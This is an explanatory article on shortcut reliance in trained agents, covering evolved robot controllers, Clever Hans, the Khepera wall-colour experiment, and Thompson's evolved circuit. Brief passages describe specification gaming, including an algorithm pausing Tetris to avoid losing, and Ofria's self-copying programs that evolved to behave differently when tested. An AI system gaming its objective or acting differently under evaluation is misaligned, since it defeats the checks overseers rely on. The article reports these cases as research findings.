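# Shortcut reliance in learned agents: acting on proxy cues that fail outside training

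## What does it mean for a learned agent to rely on a shortcut?

Shortcut reliance is a fault in machines that learn their behaviour through training. During training, the machine learns to act on an easily detected signal that accompanies success, but afterwards the signal no longer predicts success. Engineers have found this fault in image classifiers, language programs and robots. For example, an early robot with an evolved controller relied on infrared readings that became misleading when the walls changed colour.

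An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and chooses actions that change what it senses next. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent, but a program that sorts X-ray images is not, because its output for one image doesn't affect the next image it receives. Inside the agent, a controller turns sensor readings into actions. Roboticists who use artificial evolution prefer the term "controller", while machine-learning researchers call it a "policy". The designers want the agent's behaviour to depend on the target, which is some state of the world, such as the location of a charging dock. The agent has no direct access to the target, so it has to use cues, which are things it can sense that carry information about the target. Cues for the dock's location include its outline in a camera image, a light nearby, or the echo from a wall that docks usually stand against.

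The training setting is the range of situations that training drew from. A distribution shift is any difference between those situations and the ones the agent meets later. Even a change in the proportions of the same kinds of room is a distribution shift, and it can be enough to turn a good cue into a bad one.

### How training produces a controller

In artificial evolution, the engineer begins with a population of random controllers, usually small neural networks whose connection strengths form a string of numbers that the algorithm can copy and alter. Each controller drives a robot, usually a simulated one, since thousands of physical trials would take too long and cost too much. A fitness function scores the result, for example by the metres travelled without a collision. The algorithm then replaces the worst controllers with altered copies of the better ones, some with random mutations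 and some with parts from two parents, and repeats this for many generations. Selection depends only on the score, so a controller that did well for an odd reason leaves as many descendants as one that did equally well for a good reason.

Reinforcement learning usually improves a single controller by trial and error. The agent acts, and a reward function returns a number, either after every step or only at the end of an attempt. The learning algorithm uses these numbers to estimate which actions led to more reward than usual, then adjusts the controller to make those actions more probable when similar sensor readings recur. The reward doesn't indicate which part of the readings made an action good, so the adjustment strengthens the link between the action and whatever the controller was responding to at the time.

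Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations, without a score for success. People carry out the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and record its sensor readings and their own actions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the standard form in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, in which the algorithm uses recorded pairs of an observation x and an action y to fit a policy π(y|x), which gives the probability of each action given the observation. Training penalises the policy for departing from the demonstrator's action, so the policy can lower the penalty by using anything in x that helps to predict y, whether or not the demonstrator paid attention to it.

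All three methods test behaviour only in the situations they sample, so they cannot distinguish controllers that act alike in those situations but differently elsewhere. There are always many such controllers. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the optimisation finds.

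### The lamp and the dock

This example and its numbers are invented. A robot must reach a charging dock in a room it has never been in before. Its designers train it in 100 rooms, and in 98 of them an infrared lamp stands at the dock because whoever furnished the rooms plugged both into the same socket. Training selects one of two controllers. One heads for the lamp and reaches the dock in 98% of the rooms. The other recognises the dock by its shape in the camera image. It works wherever the lamp is, but glare or a badly placed chair sometimes makes it fail, so it reaches the dock in 95% of the rooms.

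Evolution and reinforcement learning both favour the rule that scores higher, so training keeps "go to the lamp". Imitation learning produces much the same rule, because the direction of the lamp matches the human driver's heading in 98 of 100 rooms.

Then the robot goes to work in other buildings, where the lamp is at the dock in only 30% of the rooms. "Go to the lamp" now succeeds in 30% of them, while "recognise the dock" still succeeds in 95%. The controller hasn't changed, but going to the lamp has gone from three percentage points better than recognising the dock to 65 points worse.

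If the lamps had been placed randomly in the training rooms, the lamp rule would have scored badly from the start and training would have eliminated it. The shortcut was possible because the lamp and dock appeared together in the training data.

Training did not necessarily go wrong. If a fraction q of the rooms the robot will ever enter resemble the training rooms and the rest resemble the later ones, the lamp rule succeeds in 98q + 30(1 − q) per cent of them. This exceeds 95 per cent when q is above 65/68, or about 96 per cent, so a designer who expected almost all rooms to resemble the training rooms would do well to keep the lamp rule.

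### Reliance as a fact about the controller

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, give a definition that fits agents well. They split the observation into a core feature u, the factors that the task really turns on, and a shortcut feature v, factors that accompany u in the training data without mattering to the task. Write a for the action. A policy free of the shortcut satisfies

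P(a|u,v) = P(a|u).

The equation means that once u is fixed, v makes no difference to the probability of any action. A policy that relies on the shortcut violates the equation, so changing v while u stays fixed changes what the agent does. In the example, u is the dock's appearance and position, and v is the lamp's position. If the lamp is moved across the room and the dock stays where it is, the controller that recognises the dock drives the same path as before, but the controller that follows the lamp changes direction.

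Reliance can be partial. A controller might steer by the dock's shape when the camera image is clear and by the lamp when it is not, violating the equation only when the image is unclear. Tong and colleagues propose measuring the degree of dependence with the conditional mutual information I(a;v|u), the amount of information v gives about the action to someone who already knows u. It is zero for a policy that ignores v.

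The measure can miss total reliance when it is calculated on training data alone, because the data may contain few or no situations in which u and v differ. In a simplified version of the example, every room has two alcoves, the dock and the lamp are each in one of them, possibly the same one, and the controller always drives to the lamp. The measure then equals the uncertainty about the lamp's alcove that remains once the dock's alcove is known. It is 0 bits if the lamp stood at the dock in every training room, about 0.14 bits if it did so in 98 rooms out of 100, and 1 bit if a coin toss decided the lamp's alcove, although the controller is the same in all three cases.

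The equation describes the controller only if it holds for combinations of u and v that somebody would have to set up by hand, including combinations that never occurred in training. Reliance is in this sense counterfactual, because it depends on what the controller would do if the cue were different. A robot that relies on a lamp at the dock may never fail because of it if every room it works in has a lamp there.

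Failure after a shift in conditions does not prove that an agent relies on a shortcut. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on programs that detect faked speech, calls fragility "the observable symptom, not the definition" of shortcut reliance. A change in recording conditions degrades almost any detector, including one that learned the right features. Diagnosing reliance requires changing the suspected cue while preserving the genuine evidence.

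Xing and colleagues tried this kind of intervention on a robot. They fine-tuned π0, a general-purpose policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, on two batches of demonstrations. One batch paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C, and the other paired viewpoint B with instruction D. When they then gave instruction D from viewpoint A, the robot carried out C. It had chosen the task based on the camera viewpoint when it should have used the instruction.

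### Clever Hans and the origin of the term

The classic demonstration concerns Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German schoolteacher. Hans appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, and answered by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he found out what the horse was doing. Von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right under these conditions, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums and knew the answers.

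Hans therefore needed a cue from the questioner, and a test with large blinders showed that the cue was visual. Hans answered 89% of the questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort from them cannot explain the difference.

Hans's cue was the questioner's posture. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they involuntarily gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and Hans stopped. Pfungst then controlled the cue deliberately by asking for the sum of 3 and 4 and not moving until the fourteenth tap. Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had the same outcome.

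In the notation above, u is the sum and v is the questioner's posture. The question fixed u at 7, Pfungst altered v, and the action changed with v. This is better evidence than the blinders provide. A horse that could do arithmetic but needed to see a familiar person to perform at all would also have failed with the questioner hidden, but it would not have tapped 14 when the posture changed.

The general term is much more recent. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures researchers had studied under separate names, such as "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", were symptoms of a single problem. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

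Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, because the moons were smaller, and so would using shape, as people do. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network cannot infer from such training data which of these rules its makers intended.

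### A shortcut relative to what?

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Later definitions make this dependence explicit. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study software that chooses an optimisation method for a given problem, but their definition is general. They call a feature spurious if, in training, it carries information about the right answer that the core feature lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information. Because the definition depends on both the training and deployment distributions, a feature that is spurious in one deployment can be useful in another.

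A cue that does not cause the right answer is not always a shortcut, so a causal definition does not escape this relativity. Bell and Wang give the example of predicting tides from the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, and neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so a model that used brightness might do reasonably well. When they surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious", Bell and Wang found very few papers that relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed to generalise, because no human would use it, or because it did harm.

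Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, likewise report that the field has no unified formal definition. They distinguish three criteria used to identify shortcuts: failure under distribution shift, lack of a causal link, and brittleness, where tiny adversarial changes to the input disrupt the feature. These criteria do not pick out the same cues. The lamp meets the first two but not the third, because slight changes to the sensor readings will not hide a bright lamp. For agents, the most important criterion is failure across the intended settings, because designers mainly need to know whether the machine will act properly where they plan to use it.

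To say that a controller relies on a shortcut, then, is to make two claims. The first is that its actions depend on v when u is held fixed, which an experiment on the controller can settle. The second is that v does not correlate with success across the intended range of settings. Experiments on the controller cannot test this second claim, because it depends on what the world is like and on where the designers want the agent to work, which they often have not decided precisely.

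### Neighbouring faults

Unlike random errors, errors caused by a shortcut can be predicted from the cue. When glare defeats the controller that recognises docks, the robot may end up anywhere, but anyone who knows where the lamp is can predict the lamp-follower's mistakes. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, use this difference in tests that pair a robot's instruction with a visual cue from another task. They report successes and a "shortcut rate", the share of episodes in which the robot attempts the task that belongs to the cue. A robot that fumbles lowers the success rate but does not change the shortcut rate. Some definitions do not separate shortcuts from random error. Under the one that Li and colleagues propose, any classifier that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature.

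Memorising single cases fails sooner than a shortcut does. A controller that had stored a route for each of the 100 training rooms would have no route for the next room, even if the lamp were at the dock, while the lamp rule would have a 98% chance of working in that next room. Geirhos and colleagues use this difference to separate overfitting from shortcuts. An overfitted rule fails on new samples from the training distribution, whereas a shortcut works on those samples but fails when the distribution changes. Testing on a randomly held-out part of the data, the usual check in machine learning, therefore detects memorising but not shortcuts.

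Specification gaming means scoring well on a flawed objective without doing what its designers meant. One algorithm learned to pause Tetris so that it could not lose, instead of learning to play. Geirhos and colleagues count this as a shortcut too, but it needs a different fix from the lamp example. Pausing would satisfy the Tetris objective anywhere, so the objective needs rewriting. The robot's objective, reaching the dock, was what its designers wanted, and the lamp rule scores poorly on it once the rooms change. If the robot still drives capably, but to a lamp with no dock beside it, this may be goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent trained on a correct signal competently pursues the wrong goal.

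## How did changing the colour of the walls defeat a robot guided by infrared?

In *Evolution of Adaptive Synapses*, Urzelai and Floreano (2001) of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in an arena with white walls. They then tested the controllers with grey and black walls, which made the robot's infrared readings misleading. Controllers with fixed connection strengths never completed their task in the darker arenas. Controllers that kept adjusting their connection strengths still completed it, though with lower scores.

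### What an infrared sensor measures

The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled research robot a few centimetres across, with eight infrared sensors around its body, each containing an emitter and a receiver. According to the manufacturer's *Khepera User Manual* (K-Team, 1999), each sensor measures the infrared light around it with the emitter off, measures it again with the emitter on, and subtracts the first reading from the second. The difference is the robot's own light reflected by nearby objects.

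The sensor reading rises as the robot approaches a wall, because a nearer wall returns more light. But a white wall also returns more light than a black one at the same distance, so the reading depends on both distance and reflectance, the fraction of the light that a surface sends back. The robot cannot separate the two from a single reading.

A simplified model makes the problem concrete:

reading = k × reflectance / distance²

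Here k stands for properties of the sensor, such as the brightness of its emitter. If k is 4,000, with distance in centimetres, a white wall with a reflectance of 0.8 gives a reading of 200 at 4 cm, and a dark wall with a reflectance of 0.2 gives 50. The dark wall gives 200 only at 2 cm, half the distance, because it has a quarter of the reflectance.

Suppose a controller turns the robot away from the wall whenever the infrared reading reaches 200, and the robot needs 3 cm of space to turn. This always works in the white arena, where the robot starts turning 4 cm from the wall, but always fails in the dark arena, where it starts only 2 cm away.

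Real sensors follow this formula only roughly, partly because their readings have an upper limit. In *Khepera2 IR Sensors Report*, Bureau (2002) tested the Khepera's successor for K-Team. The sensors gave their maximum reading 1 cm from white paper, but the front sensors still gave it 7 cm from paper made to reflect infrared. Differences between sensors add to the error. K-Team measured the same wall with six sensors on one robot and got six different curves.

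Engineers who need accurate distances calibrate the sensors for the surfaces and lighting they expect. Farias, Fabregas and colleagues (2018), in *A Neural Network Approach for Building An Obstacle Detection Model*, did this for a later Khepera because the manufacturer's standard conversion from readings to distances was not tuned to individual sensors. Benet, Blanes and colleagues (2002), in *Using infrared sensors for distance measurement in mobile robots*, explain that roboticists mostly used infrared sensors to avoid obstacles because the readings depend on the surface. Avoiding obstacles requires only a rough estimate of distance, but Urzelai and Floreano's robots failed even at this task.

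### The light-switching task

The arena was rectangular, with a lamp at one end that was off at the start. The robot could turn it on by driving over a black patch of floor at the other end. A black stripe on the wall above the patch made the place visible to the robot's camera. A grey patch lay under the lamp. The robot started at a random position and orientation and had 50 seconds, divided into 500 steps of 100 milliseconds.

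The fitness function was the number of steps the robot spent on the grey patch with the lamp on, divided by 500. It had no terms for avoiding walls or finding the switch, so a robot that did not complete the whole sequence scored 0. A score of 1 was impossible because the journey took time. A robot steered by hand scored about 0.75.

The controller was a network of 12 neurons. Four received infrared proximity readings, three received ambient light readings from the same sensors, three received averages from parts of the camera image, and two set the speeds of the wheels. Every neuron had a connection to every neuron, including itself, which made 144 connections. At each step, the network updated the activation y of each neuron i:

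yᵢ ← σ(Σⱼ wᵢⱼyⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here, wᵢⱼ is the weight (strength) of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, Iᵢ is the sensor input, and σ is a function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Because the neurons feed back into one another, the network can retain traces of earlier readings.

### Fixed, adaptive and noisy weights

Urzelai and Floreano evolved three kinds of controller. In the fixed-weight kind, evolution set the sign and strength of each connection, and these stayed the same throughout the robot's 50-second life in the arena.

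In the adaptive controllers, evolution set the signs of the connections and the rules by which their strengths changed. Each life began with small random weights between 0 and 0.1. Every 100 milliseconds, the network added ηΔw to each weight, where η is a learning rate and Δw comes from one of four rules based on an idea of the psychologist Donald Hebb: a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The simplest rule is

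Δw = (1 − w)xy

where x and y are the activations of the sending and receiving neurons. With w = 0.05, x = 0.8, y = 0.5 and η = 0.3, the weight rises by 0.114 in one step. At w = 0.9, the same activity adds only 0.012, so the weight never exceeds 1. The other three rules can also weaken a connection when its two neurons differ in activity.

The adaptive robots received no reward or correction during their lives. Their weights changed only in response to activity in the network, which depended on what the robot sensed and did.

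The noisy controllers were a control condition. Evolution set their weights, and the network added a new random number to each weight at every step. If random variation alone had made controllers robust, they should have done well too.

The controllers evolved in simulation, using readings sampled from the sensors with 5% noise added. Each population had 100 controllers and evolved for 200 generations. In each generation, the best 20 left five copies each, subject to mutation and recombination. Urzelai and Floreano repeated this ten times for each condition. By the end, the best adaptive controllers scored about 0.6 and the best fixed-weight controllers about 0.5. The adaptive controllers took only 40 generations to reach a level that took the fixed-weight ones more than 100. The noisy controllers did much worse than either.

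### Repainting the walls

Urzelai and Floreano tested the best controller from each run's last generation ten times with each wall colour. They recoloured only the bottom of the walls, which changed the infrared readings but not the camera image. The task, the stripe and the lamp stayed the same.

None of the fixed-weight controllers solved the task with grey or black walls. The adaptive controllers generally scored lower than with white walls but still succeeded. The scores below are averages over ten tests of one typical robot of each kind.

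| Controller | White walls | Darker walls, better result | Darker walls, worse result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | 0.472 | 0.398 | 0.330 |
| Fixed weights | 0.358 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Noisy weights | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

The adaptive robot lost about 16% of its score in one of the darker arenas and 30% in the other. The fixed-weight robot lost its entire score because it got stuck against the walls. Urzelai and Floreano's explanation, which matches the simplified model, is that the sensors detected darker walls only at close range, so movements that were safe among white walls led to collisions. Random movements freed the noisy robot from the walls, but it rarely completed the task.

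This result fits the earlier definition of shortcut reliance, with u as the robot's distance from a wall and v as the wall's reflectance. Changing v while u stayed the same changed the robot's behaviour. Every wall had been white during evolution, so v never varied and the dependence stayed hidden. The random starting positions did not reveal it because they varied the robot's distance from the walls but not the relation between distance and infrared reading.

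### New layouts and a new robot

Repainting the walls exposed one regularity that the fixed-weight controllers relied on, and another test showed that they also relied on the layout of the arena. When Urzelai and Floreano placed the switch, the lamp area and the robot at random positions in simulation, the fixed-weight controllers lost about 65% of their fitness and the adaptive ones about 25%.

The infrared readings were as reliable in this test as before, so something else lowered the scores. In the original arena, a typical fixed-weight robot drove in loops and turned away from walls until its path happened to cross the right places. When both areas were against the same wall, the robot turned away from the walls as it approached the light, and its average score fell from 0.371 to 0.008. An adaptive robot made some extra manoeuvres, and its score fell from 0.442 to 0.306.

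Urzelai and Floreano also moved the controllers from simulation to a physical Khepera robot. Such transfers often fail because of the reality gap, the difference between a simulation and the physical world. The adaptive controllers lost less performance than the fixed-weight ones, although some circled the grey patch without stopping on it. The fixed-weight robots often got stuck against walls or could not approach the light, even though the physical walls were white. *Evolutionary Robotics* (2000), their earlier paper on the same transfers, attributes these failures to differences between simulated and real sensors.

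The researchers then put the controllers on the Koala, a six-wheeled robot measuring 32 by 32 cm, without evolving them further. A typical adaptive controller averaged a score of 0.322 on it, and a typical fixed-weight controller 0.071. The fixed-weight robot drove in loops, was not drawn to the stripe or the light, and scored only when it happened to cross the right places.

The Koala's infrared sensors have a longer range than the Khepera's. In the simplified model, this means a larger k, so any given reading occurs at a greater distance, as it does with a paler wall. But the Koala also differs in size, shape and wheels, so its results cannot show how much of the loss came from infrared. The wall test is better evidence of infrared's role because it changed so little.

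### Was there a better rule to find?

The Khepera had no obvious alternative to infrared, unlike the lamp-following robot in the earlier example, which could have used the shape of the dock instead of the lamp. The Khepera's camera covered only 36 degrees and gave the network just three brightness averages, so infrared was its main evidence of how close a wall was. Responding to a given reading as if it always meant the same distance was a bigger fault than using infrared.

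In the simplified model, a better response is possible. Suppose the robot takes a reading R₁, drives a distance s straight towards the wall, and takes a second reading R₂. Dividing one reading by the other cancels both k and the reflectance. If r is the square root of R₂/R₁, the distance from the wall at the first reading was

distance = s × r / (r − 1)

If the reading is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, a robot whose reading rises from 50 to 200 as it drives 2 cm towards a wall must have started 4 cm away. A rise from 200 to 800 gives the same answer, although the wall is four times as reflective. A network that retains traces of earlier readings could in principle learn something like this calculation. But noise would make it unreliable over short distances, and a single reading was enough among white walls, so the more complicated rule had no selective advantage.

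A robot pressed against a dark wall is not competently pursuing any goal, so this was a capability failure, in which the robots lost a skill rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

### How much of the difference came from adaptation?

The adaptive and fixed-weight controllers differed in how their genes encoded the connections, as well as in whether their weights changed. The fixed-weight controllers had a five-bit gene for each of the 144 connections, or 720 bits. The adaptive controllers had a five-bit gene for each of the 12 neurons, or 60 bits, and all the connections into a neuron shared the same rule and learning rate. The shorter code might itself have helped the adaptive controllers, for example by giving evolution fewer genes to fit to the details of the white arena.

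Urzelai and Floreano tried fixed weights with the shorter code, but those controllers scored zero even in the original arena, so testing them with dark walls would have shown nothing. The wall test did not include adaptive weights with one gene per connection, a condition that would have helped separate the two explanations.

Other evidence does point to the changing weights. When Urzelai and Floreano stopped the weights of a successful adaptive controller from changing, it scored zero. Fixing the weights at small random values, at their maximum, or at their averages from a successful run did not work. So this controller needed changing weights to do the task at all, although the test does not show how it coped with dark walls.

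Recordings showed that most of the controller's weights shifted temporarily whenever the robot came close to a wall, as it redeveloped the ability to move away. This may explain its success, because a controller that redevelops avoidance at each wall may depend less on a particular sensor reading than one whose response is fixed from the start.

The robots' routes may also have affected their scores. The fixed-weight robots looped around the arena and used the walls to steer, while the adaptive robots drove fairly directly to the stripe and then to the lamp. Robots that steer by walls are more likely to fail when wall readings change, even if they are no worse at avoiding walls in general. The scores do not separate this effect from the benefit of adaptation.

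The adaptive robots also depended on regularities in their training. When Urzelai and Floreano switched the lamp off after an adaptive robot had reached it, the robot turned on the spot and did not go back to the switch. No robot had needed to perform the sequence twice during evolution. Partly for this reason, they avoided calling the process "learning", as they had no evidence that the controllers acquired new knowledge or skills.

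### Later robots with changing weights

Newer experiments have applied the same remedy to more complex machines. In *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025) evolved controllers in simulation for a six-legged robot with 18 joints. They compared Hebbian networks with ordinary fixed-weight networks and with LSTMs, which have fixed weights but a built-in memory. All three performed similarly in simulation. On the physical robot, the best Hebbian controller walked at about 7 cm per second, while the other two kinds barely moved in 20 seconds.

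This comparison partly addresses the encoding problem, because the LSTM had about as many evolved parameters as the Hebbian network (22,686 against 21,760). It is weaker evidence about shortcuts. Leung and colleagues suspect that the failed controllers relied on the simulated robot's weight distribution, joints and friction, but they did not vary these one at a time. Randomising the simulation is also a common way to make fixed-weight controllers more robust, and they trained all the controllers without it, so the fixed-weight networks might have done better with different training.

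In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025), Hammami, Barbulescu and colleagues evolved a fixed-weight controller for a small simulated wheeled robot under bright background lighting. The robot had to turn right in a T-shaped maze if a light was present and left if it was absent. When they dimmed the background to a tenth of its level, the error in the robot's final position rose from about 0.03 to 0.39 on left turns and 0.54 on right turns. Allowing the weights to change during the run brought the errors back to 0.03.

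Under the original lighting, however, the same weight changes caused a controller that had worked well to fail. The robot went straight to the left and got stuck near the wall. Hammami and colleagues blame a learning rate that was too high for familiar conditions. In a separate test with added obstacles, they used a rate less than a hundredth as large.

The evidence for the recovery is thin because it covers one left turn and one right turn per lighting condition. The method also adjusts the learning rate using the robot's current fitness, which depends partly on its distance from the goal. A robot outside the laboratory would often have no such measurement, whereas Urzelai and Floreano's robots adapted without any score.

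The designer must therefore decide how much a controller should change, and when. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) rescales the weights as they change, so that they settle into fixed values or repeating cycles. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) regulates the changes with a mismatch signal that the network already produces while interpreting its sensor readings. The signal is needed because each change in the weights alters the robot's next action, and therefore the observations that drive the next change.

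## What other shortcuts have evolved robots and circuits found?

Other evolved controllers have depended on the daylight in a laboratory, the order in which food and poison appeared, the physical quirks of a microchip, the lengths of an arena's walls, and signals from rival robots. Few of these cases include a test as clear as repainting the walls. Some researchers removed the regularity a controller relied on and measured how much performance fell, while others worked out the shortcut from the controller's wiring or mentioned a failure in passing.

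### A triangle, a rectangle and the light in the room

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994) evolved robots that steered by vision in *Seeing the Light*. They tested every controller on physical equipment because realistic images were hard to simulate. The robot was a cylinder 15 cm across that hung from an overhead frame, and motors moved it as though it had two wheels. Its camera took 64-by-64-pixel images, but the controller received only the average brightness of three circular patches. Evolution set the size and position of the patches along with the wiring of the controller's network.

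In one task, a triangle and a rectangle of white paper, each 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high, hung on a dark wall. The fitness function rewarded the robot for approaching the triangle and penalised it for coming close to the rectangle. After about 15 generations, the fittest controller went to the triangle from all four starting positions, using only two of its three patches.

Harvey and colleagues traced the wiring to find out how. The robot drove straight ahead when the second patch was bright and the first was dark, and it turned when both were dark or both were bright. If it headed for the rectangle, white paper soon filled both patches and the robot turned away. If it headed for the triangle, the first patch sometimes brightened too, but a slight turn darkened it again and the robot carried on. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997) describe this in *Artificial Evolution* as fixating on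 the triangle's sloping edge.

A sloping edge distinguishes an upright triangle from an upright rectangle, so relying on it is a shortcut only if the designers want the robot to handle other shapes or angles. The controller worked from many new starting points and with the two shapes in different relative positions, so the robot was not simply driving to a fixed place. Testing the robot with a tilted rectangle would have shown whether it approached any sloping white edge, but Harvey and colleagues report no such test.

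Lighting caused a clearer failure. Before Harvey and colleagues screened their equipment from daylight, controllers that worked well by day did badly at night under artificial light alone, and vice versa. They give no figures and do not say how many controllers they tried. The result did not surprise them, because each controller's evaluation lasted only about three minutes. A run of 15 generations, with 30 controllers in each, lasted nearly a day and could include both kinds of light, but each evaluation rewarded performance only in the light at that moment.

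In an earlier task, the robot had to approach a single white target 22 cm wide. Every trial began in the same corner, with the robot facing different ways, and light fell unevenly on the walls. Some of the resulting controllers relied heavily on visual features other than the target. When the researchers started these robots from other positions, or replaced the target with a moving white cylinder, the robots tended to chase spots of reflected light on the walls. Floreano and Urzelai (2000), in *Evolutionary Robots*, warn more generally that a robot that always starts from the same position quickly reaches a high score but may fail from other positions.

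The same task also produced a controller that mainly used the target itself. It turned until its first patch was bright, then drove straight for as long as the patch stayed bright. This worked from random starting positions, with smaller and differently shaped targets, and with the moving cylinder. So robust and fragile controllers had both scored high on the fitness function, and the difference between them showed only when they were tested under new conditions.

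The robust controller's ancestors had evolved to find a much larger target, 150 cm wide. A population that skipped this stage also produced high-scoring controllers, but they did much worse in new conditions. Harvey and colleagues caution that they had too few runs to say whether the extra stage caused the difference.

Even the robust controller depended on a software error that had switched off the touch sensors. One of their inputs was feeding random values into the network, which used this noise to keep the robot turning when it faced something dark. Harvey and colleagues do not report whether the controller still worked without the error.

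### Food and poison in strict alternation

In *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) studied simulated agents that had to learn new associations without losing old ones. An agent met items one at a time and either ate or ignored each. Half the items were nutritious and half were poisonous, and the researchers randomly reassigned which were which for each lifetime so that evolution could not build in the answers. The agent had to try an item and remember whether it brought reward or punishment. Eight inputs to its network identified the item, and two signalled reward and punishment.

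*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers who use artificial evolution, describes a shortcut found in an experiment that at first presented food and poison in strict alternation. Some networks scored highly although they had almost no connections and ignored even the inputs that identified the items. They reversed the most recent outcome, so after eating food, an agent skipped the next item and ate the one after that.

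The problem was not visible in the scores. The researchers noticed it because the networks were too sparse to be learning what the task required, and they fixed it by randomising the order of the items. Lehman and colleagues do not report how the old networks scored afterwards, but when the order is random, an agent that eats every second item chooses correctly only half the time on average, no better than guessing.

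Randomising the order weakened the cue but did not remove it. In the published design, the agent meets two nutritious and two poisonous items each day, in random order. If the first is poisonous, two of the three left are nutritious, so the next is more likely to be nutritious than poisonous. An agent that remembers each item can do better than one that relies on this cue, because once it has tried all the items it can choose correctly every time.

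By the earlier definitions, this case is a shortcut rather than specification gaming, although Lehman and colleagues group it with badly specified fitness functions. The researchers wanted agents that ate food and avoided poison, and they corrected the order of the items rather than the score.

Another story in the collection shows that a first attempt to block a shortcut may fail. Charles Ofria was studying populations of small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so the system tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The test always supplied the same inputs, and programs evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs but copied themselves quickly outside the test.

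Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and some programs evolved to perform them only some of the time. These programs sometimes passed the test and then copied faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each line of descent and deleting any program that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

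### A circuit that depended on its chip

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved an electronic circuit on a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can change. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Evolution selected the circuit in the same way as the robots' controllers, but it was not an agent, because its output did not affect the next signal it received.

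The task was hard because Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. The circuit had to measure the one-millisecond period of a 1 kHz wave, which is at least 200,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through one cell.

Each candidate circuit used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits specified its cells and connections. The fitness function measured the difference between the average output voltages for the two signals. Thompson evolved a population of 50 circuits for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By the end, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

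Thompson tested which cells mattered by holding each one's output constant in turn and keeping every change that did not reduce performance. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, so they must have influenced the circuit in another way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

Because the circuit had no clock, its timing depended on electrical properties that vary with temperature. The chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C during evolution, and Thompson then tested it outside that range. At 43°C, the output for the 10 kHz signal, which should have stayed at 5 volts, occasionally dropped to 0 for a moment. At 23.5°C, the output for the 1 kHz signal, which should have stayed at 0, briefly jumped to 5 volts.

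In these measurements, the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range that the population had experienced and began to make occasional errors outside it. The circuit is often thought to be more delicate than this. Lehman and colleagues, for example, write that it worked only in the specific temperature conditions of the laboratory.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness in the new region, and after 100 more generations the population had fully recovered. The original circuit was later less reliable on a second chip of the same model. It also failed in simulation and when engineers rebuilt it from separate components. The engineers could not identify the physical effect it used to measure time.

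The temperature and the chip had barely varied during evolution, like the white walls in the Khepera experiment. Thompson tested the circuit unusually thoroughly, but it came from a single evolutionary run.

### Finding a place from the lengths of the walls

Rats can learn to return to a particular place in an arena, and a common explanation is that they process its geometry in complex ways. Floreano and Urzelai describe an experiment in which Orazio Miglino and Henrik Lund evolved Khepera robots under the conditions that earlier researchers had used for rats. The robots performed as well as the rats by relying on a simple regularity, without any complex reasoning about space.

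The robots used simple sequences of sensing and movement that exploited the arena's long and short walls. Certain rotations, combined with the layout of the walls, made them likely to reach the target wherever they started. As a hypothetical example, a robot that follows the walls clockwise and stops at the end of a long one can stop at only two of a rectangle's four corners. If the target is at one of those two, the robot has doubled its chance of finding it without using a map.

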